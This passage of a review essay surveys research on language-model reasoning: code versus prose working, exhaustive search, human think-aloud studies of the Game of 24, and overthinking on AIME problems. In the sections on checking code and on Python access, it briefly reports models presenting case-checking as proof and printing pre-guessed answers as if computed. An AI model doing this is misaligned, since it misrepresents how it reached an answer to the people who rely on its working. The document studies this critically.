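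Executing code helped most on 360 versions of tasks that no known method always solves quickly. Executed code solved 69.7% of these, compared with 17.6% for prose and 16.8% for simulated code. All three methods scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks. These included some sorting and scheduling tasks that are easy to program, so the researchers probably posed or marked them badly. The ten tasks made up only about a tenth of the versions, so they do little to explain the low scores overall.

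Tong and colleagues also translated programs into prose and gave models the translations as working. The results were not statistically significantly different from those with working originally written in prose. With Claude Haiku 4.5, though, the translations were consistently somewhat worse, at 52.0% compared with 56.5% in the main test. This is therefore weaker evidence than the main comparison that the notation is unimportant.

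### Newer models

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini Flash, and two models from Mistral. None was among the strongest models even in 2025. An appendix reports a smaller test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 350 problems. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% (149 of 350) | 41.4% (145 of 350) | 54.0% (175 of 324) |
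| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% (174 of 330) | 73.4% (116 of 158) | 77.5% (107 of 138) |

GPT-5.4 shows the original pattern with a smaller gap. Even if all 26 missing results counted as wrong, executed code would lead with 50%. The figures for Opus 4.6 are very weak evidence. They leave out more than half of its results with code, apparently because software could not read them. If the missing results counted as wrong, prose would score 50%, simulated code 33% and executed code 31%.

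Other work suggests that stronger models simulate programs better but still have trouble with complicated ones. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) tested models on reasoning forwards about what a program does and backwards about how a different input would change it. Grok-4's combined score was about 80% on the simplest of three sets of programs and about 51% on the most complex. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes models that can write difficult programs but still fail at simple, exact steps in prose. Its remedy is to run programs, record what they do, and have a model write prose reasoning that follows the record. An imitator trained on this prose would be learning a computer's steps, written out in human language.

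GPT-5 made roughly one error per 10,000 steps when keeping running totals, which suggests that careful prose may be enough for a calculation of a few hundred steps. Prose would still be useless for a search through a million selections.

### What stayed in prose

Most problems outside computer science have no obvious program that would solve them. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) introduce CodeAdapt, a method that gives a model up to ten turns in which it can write prose, run Python and read the results.

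The model first practises on five problems from each task to produce its own worked examples, so no person writes them. It makes six attempts at each problem, and the system tests the best attempts as examples for the other four problems. The system keeps the two that help most, which makes it less likely to keep an answer that came from a lucky trick.

The researchers compared four ordinary models that used CodeAdapt with four related reasoning models, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The table gives average scores out of 100. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, except the score for unrelated words, which measures how different the words are.

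| Task | CodeAdapt | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing with required words or structure (Collie) | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Thinking of unrelated words | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting misspellings | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown) | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 48.8 | 71.8 |
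| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 72.7 | 72.8 |

CodeAdapt did better on six of the eight tasks and for three of the four pairs of models. It did much worse on the AIME.

The comparison favours CodeAdapt in one respect, because its models saw two worked examples and the reasoning models saw none. The researchers therefore gave two of the ordinary models similarly chosen examples in prose, without code. DeepSeek V3 averaged 44.7 in plain prose, 50.1 with the prose examples, and 70.1 with examples and code. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 47.6 to 53.5 and then to 68.0. Code therefore accounted for most of the gain, but without examples, access to Python raised the four models' average only from 46.6 to 48.3, and their Countdown scores fell.

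According to an analysis of Gemini's records, its use of code varied with the task. On logic puzzles, Gemini did about 80% of its reasoning in code and usually tried every possibility. The share was about 20% on the AIME and about 10% when it had to think of unrelated words. It rarely used code on the reading questions, so its gain there must have come mainly from the examples.

The model used both prose and code in writing tasks. In one, it had to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. It drafted the paragraph in prose, checked the last words with a program, found a mistake and rewrote the sentence. A careful person might also check the words, but would probably do it by hand.

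### Trying every case

A person with paper could carry out each step of the courier's program, and by Turing's argument the same is true of any other program. But checking every selection of the twenty parcels, at ten seconds each, would take about four months without a break. Someone with only paper would look for an idea that shortens the search, such as considering parcel A first.

Exhaustive search departs from the method of a person with paper, but a person with a computer might use it. The players in Relay wrote programs for their puzzles, and mathematicians have used computers in the same way. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check well over a thousand configurations. They first had to show that those configurations covered every possible map.

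A computer lets the courier rely on trying every selection for up to a few dozen parcels instead of a handful, but larger numbers still require a better method. With 60 parcels, a program testing a million selections a second would need more than 36,000 years. A better program adds the parcels one at a time and keeps only the best fee for each total weight. If the weights are whole kilograms and the limit is 100 kg, this takes about 6,000 small steps.

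Lin and Xu found models combining ideas and search in similar ways. In one geometry problem, a model first derived an equation by reasoning, then used a program to test every allowed pair of whole numbers. In another, it guessed from a simple case that a constant was √3, tested the guess numerically, and then set out to prove it. Of 512 hard problems, their version of Qwen3-8B with code solved 15.4% that the model without code never solved in 256 attempts each, and failed on 1.8% that the model without code did solve. The version with code also had extra reinforcement learning, so code may not explain the whole difference. On the problems least suited to computation, the version with code was still about nine points ahead.

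Other results suggest that when code makes it easy to search for an answer, models can do that instead of looking for a reason the answer is right. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 competition problems that code can help with but should not be enough to solve. Access to Python raised the average share of correct answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, but errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. In some solutions, the models tested many cases and then treated the result as a proof.

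A program can check many cases and still miss an exception. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A program that checked only those values would find no exception, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The courier's search, however, has only 16 possible selections, so trying them all amounts to a proof.

The average decline in reasoning was small. When GPT-5 judged pairs of solutions, it preferred the one written without code 52.4% of the time. For two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, it preferred the solutions with code, and these models' accuracy had also risen most. The decline was larger in solutions that ran more programs, though harder problems may have needed more of them. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat results from code only as hints improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%.

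Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not favor an explanation over a search, but the user sometimes has reason to prefer the explanation. The prose solution to the parcel problem shows that B and C remain the best choice as long as they pay more than $42 together, so the courier could accept up to $4 less for C without solving the problem again. The program gives only the best choice for the current fees, so the courier would have to run it again if a fee changed.

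### Checking a program and checking prose

Some work is much easier to check in code than in prose. If a ten-line program does a million additions, a reader can check the ten lines instead of every addition. Anyone can also run the program again, change a number, or test it on a case with a known answer. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Code as Agent Harness*, that software can record the intermediate values as a program runs, so a checker can find where they first go wrong.

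It is harder to confirm that those ten lines describe the right problem. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, 70% of the failures of executed code were programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer. About 9% were syntax errors, and the rest crashed or ran out of time. If the courier's program had "weight < 10" where it should have "weight <= 10", it would reject B and C and print 42, which is a believable answer. Relay's longest chain failed to find a similarly small fault in 41 turns. A reader who can't program could see in the prose solution that B and C weigh exactly 10 kg and ask why the courier couldn't take them.

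Code also partly solves the problem of working that is made up after the answer, as when a pupil copies an answer and then invents the steps. When Python prints 47, anyone can run the program to confirm that it produces that number, which isn't possible with a chain of thought in prose. But the model can still write a program that just prints an answer it has already guessed, or ignore the output when it writes its reply. The program also doesn't show why the model chose its method, so a checker can see that the model tried every selection but not whether it looked for a better method.

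## People thinking aloud and models reasoning on the same kinds of problem

A person's written working leaves out part of their reasoning, because people rarely write down an idea they reject after a second. Psychologists recover some of these ideas by asking people to think aloud while they work. Researchers have recently used language models to analyse thousands of such recordings, and have begun to compare them with the models' own reasoning traces.

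### The think-aloud method

In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem, and researchers infer the steps of their reasoning from the transcript. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon drew on such transcripts for the General Problem Solver (1961), an early program designed to simulate human thought. Simon and K. Anders Ericsson later argued more generally that what people say can be treated as scientific data.

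People who think aloud can't reread what they have said, so their speech doesn't work as a scratchpad. It is closer to an incomplete commentary on work that goes on in memory. People don't mention steps that practice has made automatic, and they may fall silent when a problem gets hard. Talking might also change how they think, though a meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that it does.

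The think-aloud method fell out of favour in cognitive science largely because transcripts take so long to analyse. Classic studies often had only one or a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated the analysis. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Each person got ten puzzles, with up to three minutes for each. Nearly a fifth of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained.

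Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. They solved 53% of their puzzles, while the people who talked solved 49% of the same ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Talking added about seven seconds to an average time of two minutes, but the same puzzles were hard for both groups.

### One puzzle drawn as a graph

Suppose the numbers are 4, 4, 6 and 8, and a player says: "Eight fours are 32, minus four is 28, minus six is 22, no. Twelve twos would do it. Eight and four is twelve, six minus four is two. Yes." Wurgaft and colleagues would represent this as a graph. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each link is something the player considered:

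- From the starting numbers {4, 4, 6, 8}, one branch runs to {4, 6, 32}, then {6, 28}, then {22}, where it stops.
- A backward link runs from the goal, {24}, to {2, 12}, because the player asked what would make 24 before knowing how to get there.
- A second branch runs from the starting numbers to {4, 6, 12}, then {2, 12}, then {24}.

The graph has seven nodes and seven links. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, and a language model wrote a short program that built a graph like this one. Other software looked for mistakes, such as a move that used an unavailable number, and gave the model up to five chances to correct them.

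To test the coding, two of the researchers drew graphs by hand for the same 50 recordings. They measured disagreement by counting the nodes and links that differ between two graphs, then dividing by the larger number of nodes plus the larger number of links. Missing the backward link in the example would give a disagreement of 1/14, or 0.07, and missing the whole failed branch would give 6/14, or 0.43. All seven language models tested agreed with the two people less than the people agreed with each other, although the scores of the best three overlapped substantially with the human ones. Coding every recording by hand would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than two hours and cost $74.

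Even a perfect graph omits some thoughts. A remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" narrows the search, but it doesn't correspond to any node or link.

### How people searched

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,152 ways to play out four numbers. The first move has six possible pairs and four operations, or 24 options. The second has three pairs, or 12 options, and the last has one pair, or 4 options, which makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152. Nobody can talk through that many in three minutes, so players have to choose what to try.

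Wurgaft and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a program that made random legal moves, and found that people kept returning to the same sequences, especially sequences of two or three moves. They used addition most, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, and seldom divided. They solved only 20% of the puzzles that require division, compared with 59% of the others. Of the people who failed a puzzle that required division, 47% never tried dividing. Paper alone would not have helped these players, because their problem was the moves they considered more than a lack of time or memory.

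Working backwards from 24, as the player in the example did, was rare. Only 9% of the recordings contained a subgoal, most often a pair of factors such as 2 and 12. Players succeeded 65% of the time when they set one subgoal and 53% of the time when they set none, but this difference shrank or disappeared when two other language models coded the recordings.

### Models playing the same kind of game

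Countdown is a version of the game in which the target changes. An imitator could in principle learn it from recordings of people, but a few thousand are not many. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used programs as demonstrators instead. Twelve simple search methods produced 500,000 records, and 57% of them reached the target. The researchers trained one small model on the full records, including the dead ends, and another on clean solutions to the same problems.

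*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of such a record, in which the program has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. It multiplies 2 by 5 to get 10, but it still has to use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It goes back and multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, but using the 5 then gives 11 or 1. It goes back again, adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and adds the other 5 to get 10. The record contains every failed attempt in full, whereas a clean solution would have only the last two steps.

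On new problems, the model trained on full records solved 51.3% and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%, but the latter got only one try. Qin and colleagues let such a model make several independent attempts, using as much computation as the model trained on search records spent on one long search. It then did better than that model on Countdown, solving most problems within ten attempts, while the model trained on search records repeated many of the program's detours. A model trained on full records therefore learns to recover from mistakes, but it also learns to make the mistakes in those records. On Sudoku, the model trained on search records did better even with equal computation.

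Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models less dependent on the search programs they had imitated. Gandhi and colleagues' models then solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve. They also spent more of their search near factors of the target. People's subgoals were mostly factors too, but the models may have learned this from the search programs, some of which already used the rule. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on search records found new and better strategies through reinforcement learning.

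Training can also stop a model from writing out any search. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229. It wrote one equation, which actually equals 504, and stopped. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) lists cases of the opposite error, in which another model found a solution to the Game of 24 and kept searching.

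Researchers often describe models' search in human terms. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) looks for four behaviours in Countdown traces, selected partly because they match human strategies: going back after an error, checking results, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. People know these strategies, but few of the Game of 24 players worked backwards, so a model that regularly does so is unlike a typical person.

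Success rates on these games are a poor way to compare people with models, because the puzzles were different and the people had three minutes. The people who talked had a success rate of 49%. GPT-4 solved 4% of its Game of 24 puzzles in 2023, according to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). In *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), a model reached 81% when a separate algorithm managed the search and used the model only to propose moves and rate positions.

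### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

The Game of 24 is easy to draw as a graph because it has few possible moves. Everyday problems have no short list of possible moves. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025, revised November 2026), Li, Kargupta and colleagues therefore looked for more general features. They took 28 elements of reasoning from the psychological literature and sorted them into four groups.

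| Group | Number | Elements, in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | staying consistent; building complex ideas from simple ones; producing new ideas from a limited stock; reasoning about concepts beyond the surface wording |
| Control of one's own reasoning | 5 | judging what one knows; noticing the circumstances; choosing a strategy; managing goals; judging progress |
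| Ways of organising material | 7 | by sequence, hierarchy, network, rank, cause, time or space |
| Operations | 12 | fitting the approach to the situation, or to the subject; checking a step; picking out what matters; changing the level of detail; dividing a problem and combining the results; recasting it; spotting patterns; generalising; reasoning forwards from facts, or backwards from a goal; going back to correct something |

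GPT-4.1 read each trace, marked the passages that showed each element, and scored the element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers developed GPT-4.1's instructions using a pilot set of human traces that two people had scored. They don't report how closely its final scores matched human ones.

Long traces contain more elements, so the researchers multiplied each score by log(368) / log(w), where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median. A score of 2 becomes 1.92 in a trace of 475 words, the median for models, and 2.04 in one of 326 words, the median for people.

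The collection contains 192,212 traces from 18 models, but most are for problems that no person in the study attempted. The direct comparison uses 30 problems written for the purpose. Ten are story problems with a definite answer, ten require a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten are open-ended cases. The researchers recorded 1,346 attempts by 236 people and took one trace per problem from each of 15 models, 450 in all. The models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest available in 2026.

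One problem concerns a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both attributed the trouble to different communication styles. The participant used 285 words and talked about feeling hurt, because "timely texting is important to me". Olmo used 744 words, began by breaking down the situation "the user described", and reasoned about it as an outsider.

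### What wrong answers look like

The models' traces contained every element that people used and scored higher on 25 of the 28. People scored 22% higher on noticing the circumstances and 7.5% higher on judging what they knew. Models scored 67% higher on setting out steps in sequence. Some of this reflects the difference between speech and writing, since a speaker can skip an obvious step that a written explanation would include.

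The differences were larger when answers were wrong or problems were open-ended. The table gives differences in average scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Element | People, right minus wrong | Models, right minus wrong | People, open-ended cases minus story problems | Models, open-ended cases minus story problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying consistent | +0.79 | +0.17 | −0.37 | −0.23 |
| Checking a step | +0.24 | +0.58 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
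| Judging progress | +0.13 | +0.60 | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Judging what one knows | −0.06 | +0.33 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Managing goals | +0.28 | +0.26 | +0.08 | −0.38 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning tended to become inconsistent, and they sometimes said that they were bad at this type of problem. The models' wrong traces were almost as consistent as their correct ones, so looking for contradictions would catch many human errors but miss most of the models'. The wrong traces did contain much less checking than the correct ones, which might be a more useful warning sign.

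These differences warrant caution for two reasons. The averages imply that only about 90 of the 450 model traces were wrong, compared with 836 of the human ones. The comparison of right and wrong answers also pools all three types of problem. Models check much less on open-ended cases, so if more of their wrong answers came from those cases, the type of problem would explain part of the gap.

Some of the link between incoherence and error in people may come from how the answers were marked. GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer was right by comparing it with a reference answer, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for problems with no definite solution. A rambling spoken answer may look worse than a polished written one even if its conclusion is sensible.

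### Building a solution before describing the problem

Li and colleagues also found that the models in the large collection most often began by reasoning forwards from the facts, for example in 36% of traces on problems with a set procedure and 45% on diagnosis problems. The traces most likely to succeed began by picking out the facts and constraints that mattered. Studies of physics students in the 1980s found a similar difference between experts, who start from a problem's underlying principles, and novices, who start from its surface features.

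This is weaker as a contrast between people and models. On the ten open-ended cases that both attempted, the typical order of reasoning in each group placed picking out what matters among the first three elements. On story problems, the successful traces of both groups began by reasoning forwards. Describing a problem first adds little when the problem already states everything relevant.

The researchers next had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the successful sequences into instructions for each type of problem. Each set of instructions led a model through seven elements in order. For a dilemma, the instructions tell the model to identify the conflicting values first, then generate options, then examine the decisive details. The researchers tested the instructions on 15 models, using 50 problems of each type, half of which the model had previously got wrong.

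| Models, by overall accuracy | Change on all problems | Change on open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | +0.8 |

Accuracy on dilemmas rose by 18.8 points for the five strongest models, which accounts for most of the 9.7-point average gain. These models could evidently carry out steps that they did not take unprompted. Weaker models may have been unable to follow a long plan and solve the problem at the same time.

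It is less clear that the order of the steps was responsible. The researchers compared their instructions with no instructions, and the version for dilemmas runs to more than 1,200 words, so any detailed advice might have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for problems without a definite solution, so the instructions could make answers more like the references without making those answers wiser.

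### Models in the role of students

Models that can reason more tidily than people might still be able to imitate untidy human reasoning when asked. Developers of tutoring software could then test lessons on simulated students. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested this with 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems in a tutoring program. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark.

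GPT-4.1's imitations of student remarks were too long, too fluent and too closely connected to what came before. Where one student said only "Two atoms," GPT-4.1 gave a worked solution from formula to final quantity. Its remarks scored 0.16 for similarity to the real ones, on a measure where 1 would mean the same content. Giving it the problem and the tutor's feedback raised the score only to 0.19 and made its remarks less like a student's in other ways, because it used the extra information to complete the solution.

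GPT-4.1 also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. The students got about 36% of their next steps right, but the model's average estimate was 69%, and it rose to 83% with the extra information. A smaller model, WizardLM-2, showed the same faults.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from text in which experts present finished solutions, without the hesitations and half-formed ideas that limited working memory produces. An imitator trained on such text mostly learns how people write after they have understood a problem. The experiment used a plain request with no examples of student speech, so it shows what these models do by default, not the best imitation they could produce.

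### What a fair comparison would need

All the human records in these studies are speech. The median record in Li and colleagues' main study is 326 words, or a few minutes of talking, and people had at most three minutes for the Game of 24. None of the studies recorded anyone writing many pages of work on one problem. The studies therefore can't show whether people with paper would keep better track of their goals and notice and correct contradictions, which might make their traces look more like a model's.

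A fair comparison would have to meet several conditions:

- **Problems too big to do mentally.** Countdown with six numbers would be suitable. By Qin and colleagues' way of counting, it has about 2.8 million ways to play instead of 1,152, and software can mark the answers. *ChainSearch* (2026) already uses this version to train and test models.
- **A complete written record.** People would work on paper or in an editor that stored every mark in order, including what they crossed out, for hours if necessary.
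- **Comparable skill.** The people would need enough experience and motivation to succeed about as often as the models, so that researchers could compare right answers with right answers on the same problem.
- **Coding checked on both sides.** A language model that codes the records may treat crossings-out and abbreviations as incoherence, so human coders would have to check its work on people and on models separately.

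No published study seems to meet all of these conditions. Li and colleagues allowed notes and web searches in their pilot, but participants had to describe their use of these tools aloud. The pilot had only 18 participants, and the researchers used the results only to develop the coding. Relay's shared documents are long written records, but each had many authors, and there are no model traces on the same problems for comparison.

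Researchers could already make a smaller comparison, because Wurgaft and colleagues have released their data and code. They could give the same 200 puzzles to current models and draw the models' traces as graphs. The graphs would show whether models also neglect division and how often they work backwards, though this would still compare models' writing with people's speech.

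## Competition mathematics and reasoning that continues past the answer

A reasoning model often reaches the right answer well before it stops writing. Overthinking is continued reasoning that doesn't improve the answer or makes it worse. Competition mathematics is convenient for studying overthinking because the problems need long working and software can mark the answers. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives school students three hours for 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

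Overthinking is easiest to see on a question that needs no working. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) prints DeepSeek-R1's response when asked for 1 plus 2. The response starts with one apple, adds two more and counts three. It then goes back over whether this means that 1 plus 2 equals 3, counts again on imaginary fingers, moves along a number line and notes that there is nothing to carry. A child might use any one of these methods, but hardly anyone would use them all. The response took 619 tokens, while a sentence giving the answer would take 17.

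### Finding where the answer first appears

To measure overthinking, researchers need to know when the model could first have answered correctly. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, find out by cutting finished traces short:

1. Split the trace at its line breaks.
2. Keep only the first line, add a fixed sentence announcing that the answer has been found, and have the model complete it.
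3. Do the same with the first two lines, the first three, and so on, and also with no lines at all.
4. Note the earliest cut that gives the right answer, and compare it with the answer at the end of the full trace.

The extra lines are verbose overthinking if the final answer is also right, and harmful overthinking if it is wrong. Verbose overthinking only wastes computation. In the apple example, cutting the trace off after the first count would almost certainly give 3, so the rest is verbose.

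Caldarella and colleagues tested two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on the 2025 AIME and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model and test | Right with no reasoning | Right with full reasoning | Right at some cut | Right answer reached, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
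| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The models did much better with full reasoning than with none. But Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 373 lines, and stopping each one at the first cut that gave a correct answer would have reduced the average to 30. This can't be done in practice, because finding that cut requires knowing the answer.

The last column probably overstates how often the models had solved the problem. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that switched among all four would count as having reached the right one. In separate tests on questions with pictures, harmful overthinking was more common when the model had to supply its own answer (24% of solved questions) than when it chose from a list (11%). Caldarella and colleagues take this as evidence against luck. Luck is also a weaker explanation on the AIME, because each problem has a thousand possible answers,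 but the exam has only 30 problems a year, so the rates are rough.

Models seldom lost a right answer through arithmetic errors. Another model examined 4,842 traces of lost answers from the picture tests and mostly found misread pictures or unjustified changes of answer. In one question about a food web, the model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation the herring would increase.

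Ending each trace once the answer had stayed the same for five lines cut the average length from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Some of the removed lines would have corrected an answer that had settled but was wrong.

### Simple questions with and without reasoning

Some models can answer either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, so the two modes can be compared directly. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues tested 14 models on simple questions in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) and concluded that reasoning made answers five to twenty times slower with little or no gain. The table shows some results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and the date questions include ones such as what the date will be 1,000 days from now.

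| Questions | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Words without | Words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Fifth-grade arithmetic | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, middle level | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

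The conclusion holds for the easiest questions, where there was almost no room for improvement. On GSM8K, reasoning removed two thirds of the errors. The researchers also argue that extra reasoning is wasted on tasks beyond a model's ability, but the largest gain in the table is on the hardest date questions.

The traces for the middle-level date questions showed two kinds of overthinking. Qwen3-235B moved back and forth between candidate answers and sometimes abandoned the right one. The smaller Qwen3-32B approached its answer more steadily and then kept checking it. Stopping after the eighth attempt at an answer would have raised the larger model's accuracy from 52.9% to 63.3% and the smaller model's from 83.8% to 84.8%, but the researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results.

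They also tried stopping after two checks in a row, a rule that doesn't require knowing the answer. It halved the length of both models' traces. The larger model's accuracy rose to 62.2%, but the smaller model's fell to 68.9%, so some of the checks that looked redundant had been correcting mistakes. Allowing a third check brought the smaller model back to 80.2%.

### Bursts of backtracking in 6,000 attempts

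The length of a reasoning trace does not show whether the model is correcting a mistake or has stopped making progress. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, therefore looked at backtracking, where a model withdraws a conclusion, redoes a step or changes its approach. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each of 60 AIME problems 100 times. The same model then scored how strongly each line backtracked, from 0 to 100. They grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into bursts.

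One of the problems reduces to finding the smallest positive whole number m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17², or 289. In one attempt, the model tried numbers of the form 2 + 17t, wrote −16 where the equation should have had −17, and concluded that no such number existed. It then recalled Hensel's lemma, a theorem that guarantees a solution here, and backtracked four times in quick succession to look for the slip. The attempt still ended with the wrong answer, 134. Although 134⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, so is 110⁴ + 1, and the correct answer is the smaller number, 110.

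Right and wrong attempts differed most in how they ended. These are the figures for the 2024 problems, including fairly mild backtracks:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 5,752 words | 14,898 words |
| Typical position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Average number of bursts | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4 to 5% | 21 to 25% |

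Nearly all the attempts contained some backtracking, and it tended to start earlier in successful ones. A late cluster of backtracking was a better sign of a wrong answer than backtracking alone. Wrong attempts also had more bursts of backtracking in 11 other combinations of model and test.

Bursts were no better than a word count at picking out failures. Discarding every attempt longer than 10,000 words removed 39% of the 2024 attempts, and 82.9% of the rest were correct. A filter based on bursts removed 47%, and 77.8% of the rest were correct. The burst filter is more useful early in an attempt, before anyone knows how long it will be.

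Bursts may also be a symptom of a hard problem rather than a cause of failure. The averages pool all the problems, so many of the wrong attempts come from problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solved. No one checked the model's scoring of its own backtracks either.

### Why models keep going

Training that rewards only the final answer strengthens every line of a successful trace, useful or not. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, suggest that models may therefore come to associate length with success. They did not test this explanation, but they did show how persistently models can keep reasoning past an answer. They inserted a complete correct solution into models' traces on AIME problems, worded as if the model had just thought of it. The models often doubted or discarded it. One model accepted the inserted answer nearly 3,000 tokens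 later, writing that it would have to do in the time available.

A second possible cause is that training penalises length little or not at all. Suppose a model has the right answer 90% of the time, and one more check would repair one in five wrong answers but spoil one in a hundred right ones. The check raises accuracy to 91.1%, so a reward for correct answers favours it even if it takes a thousand tokens. When the question is 1 plus 2, the check doesn't improve accuracy, but the reward doesn't discourage it either.

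Developers can include the length of a model's reasoning in its reward. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way that beat another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the 2024 AIME with 81% less reasoning. However, a larger model also read its work at intervals and signalled whether to continue, and both it and QwQ-32B had a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which penalises long reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show how much including length in the reward contributed.

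The same researchers found evidence of a third cause, poor judgement about when to stop. In tests on 200 mathematics questions, continuing after a word such as "wait" tended to improve the answer if the model had not yet solved the problem, and to make it worse if it had. To use such words well, a model has to detect whether its current answer is right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found signs of this information in models' internal activity, although the models did not reliably use it to stop. Models also detect early when a question lacks necessary information, yet continue to generate guesses about what the user meant.

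### Students who kept to one bad approach

People also find it hard to judge when to stop, but students tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Learning to think mathematically* (1992), the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld describes more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it whatever happened, so they were certain to fail if the approach was wrong.

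In an example from Schoenfeld's slides, also called *Learning to Think Mathematically*, two students had to place three points on a circle so that the triangle joining them was as large as possible. They guessed correctly that it would be equilateral, started to calculate its area, and were still calculating twenty minutes later. When Schoenfeld asked how the area would help, they couldn't say. It wouldn't have helped, because the area of one triangle doesn't show that every other triangle is smaller.

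A mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem behaved very differently. He spent more than half the time making sense of the problem and commented repeatedly on how the work was going. He had many unpromising ideas but dropped each before it took much time. He solved the problem, although he started with fewer of the necessary facts at hand than most of the students.

Schoenfeld taught students to monitor their work by interrupting them to ask what they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, students stuck to their first approach whether or not it was working in fewer than 20% of attempts. One pair dropped a mistaken assumption after a few minutes and a complicated calculation after another eight and a half, then started again and soon found a solution. The students had also spent a term practicing problem solving, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement.

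Schoenfeld's students who failed backtracked too little, whereas Qwen3-8B's failed attempts were full of backtracking, much of it late. The mathematician's early changes of direction look more like the model's successful attempts. The comparison can't be precise, because the students had about twenty minutes and talked as they worked, while the model could write enough to fill a short book.

A finished solution conceals all of this. For the triangle problem, a textbook might print something like the following:

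- Keep two of the points fixed. The triangle is largest when the third point is as far as possible from the line between them, which makes the two sides that meet there equal.
- If any two sides are unequal, moving the point where they meet therefore makes the triangle larger. So the largest triangle has three equal sides.

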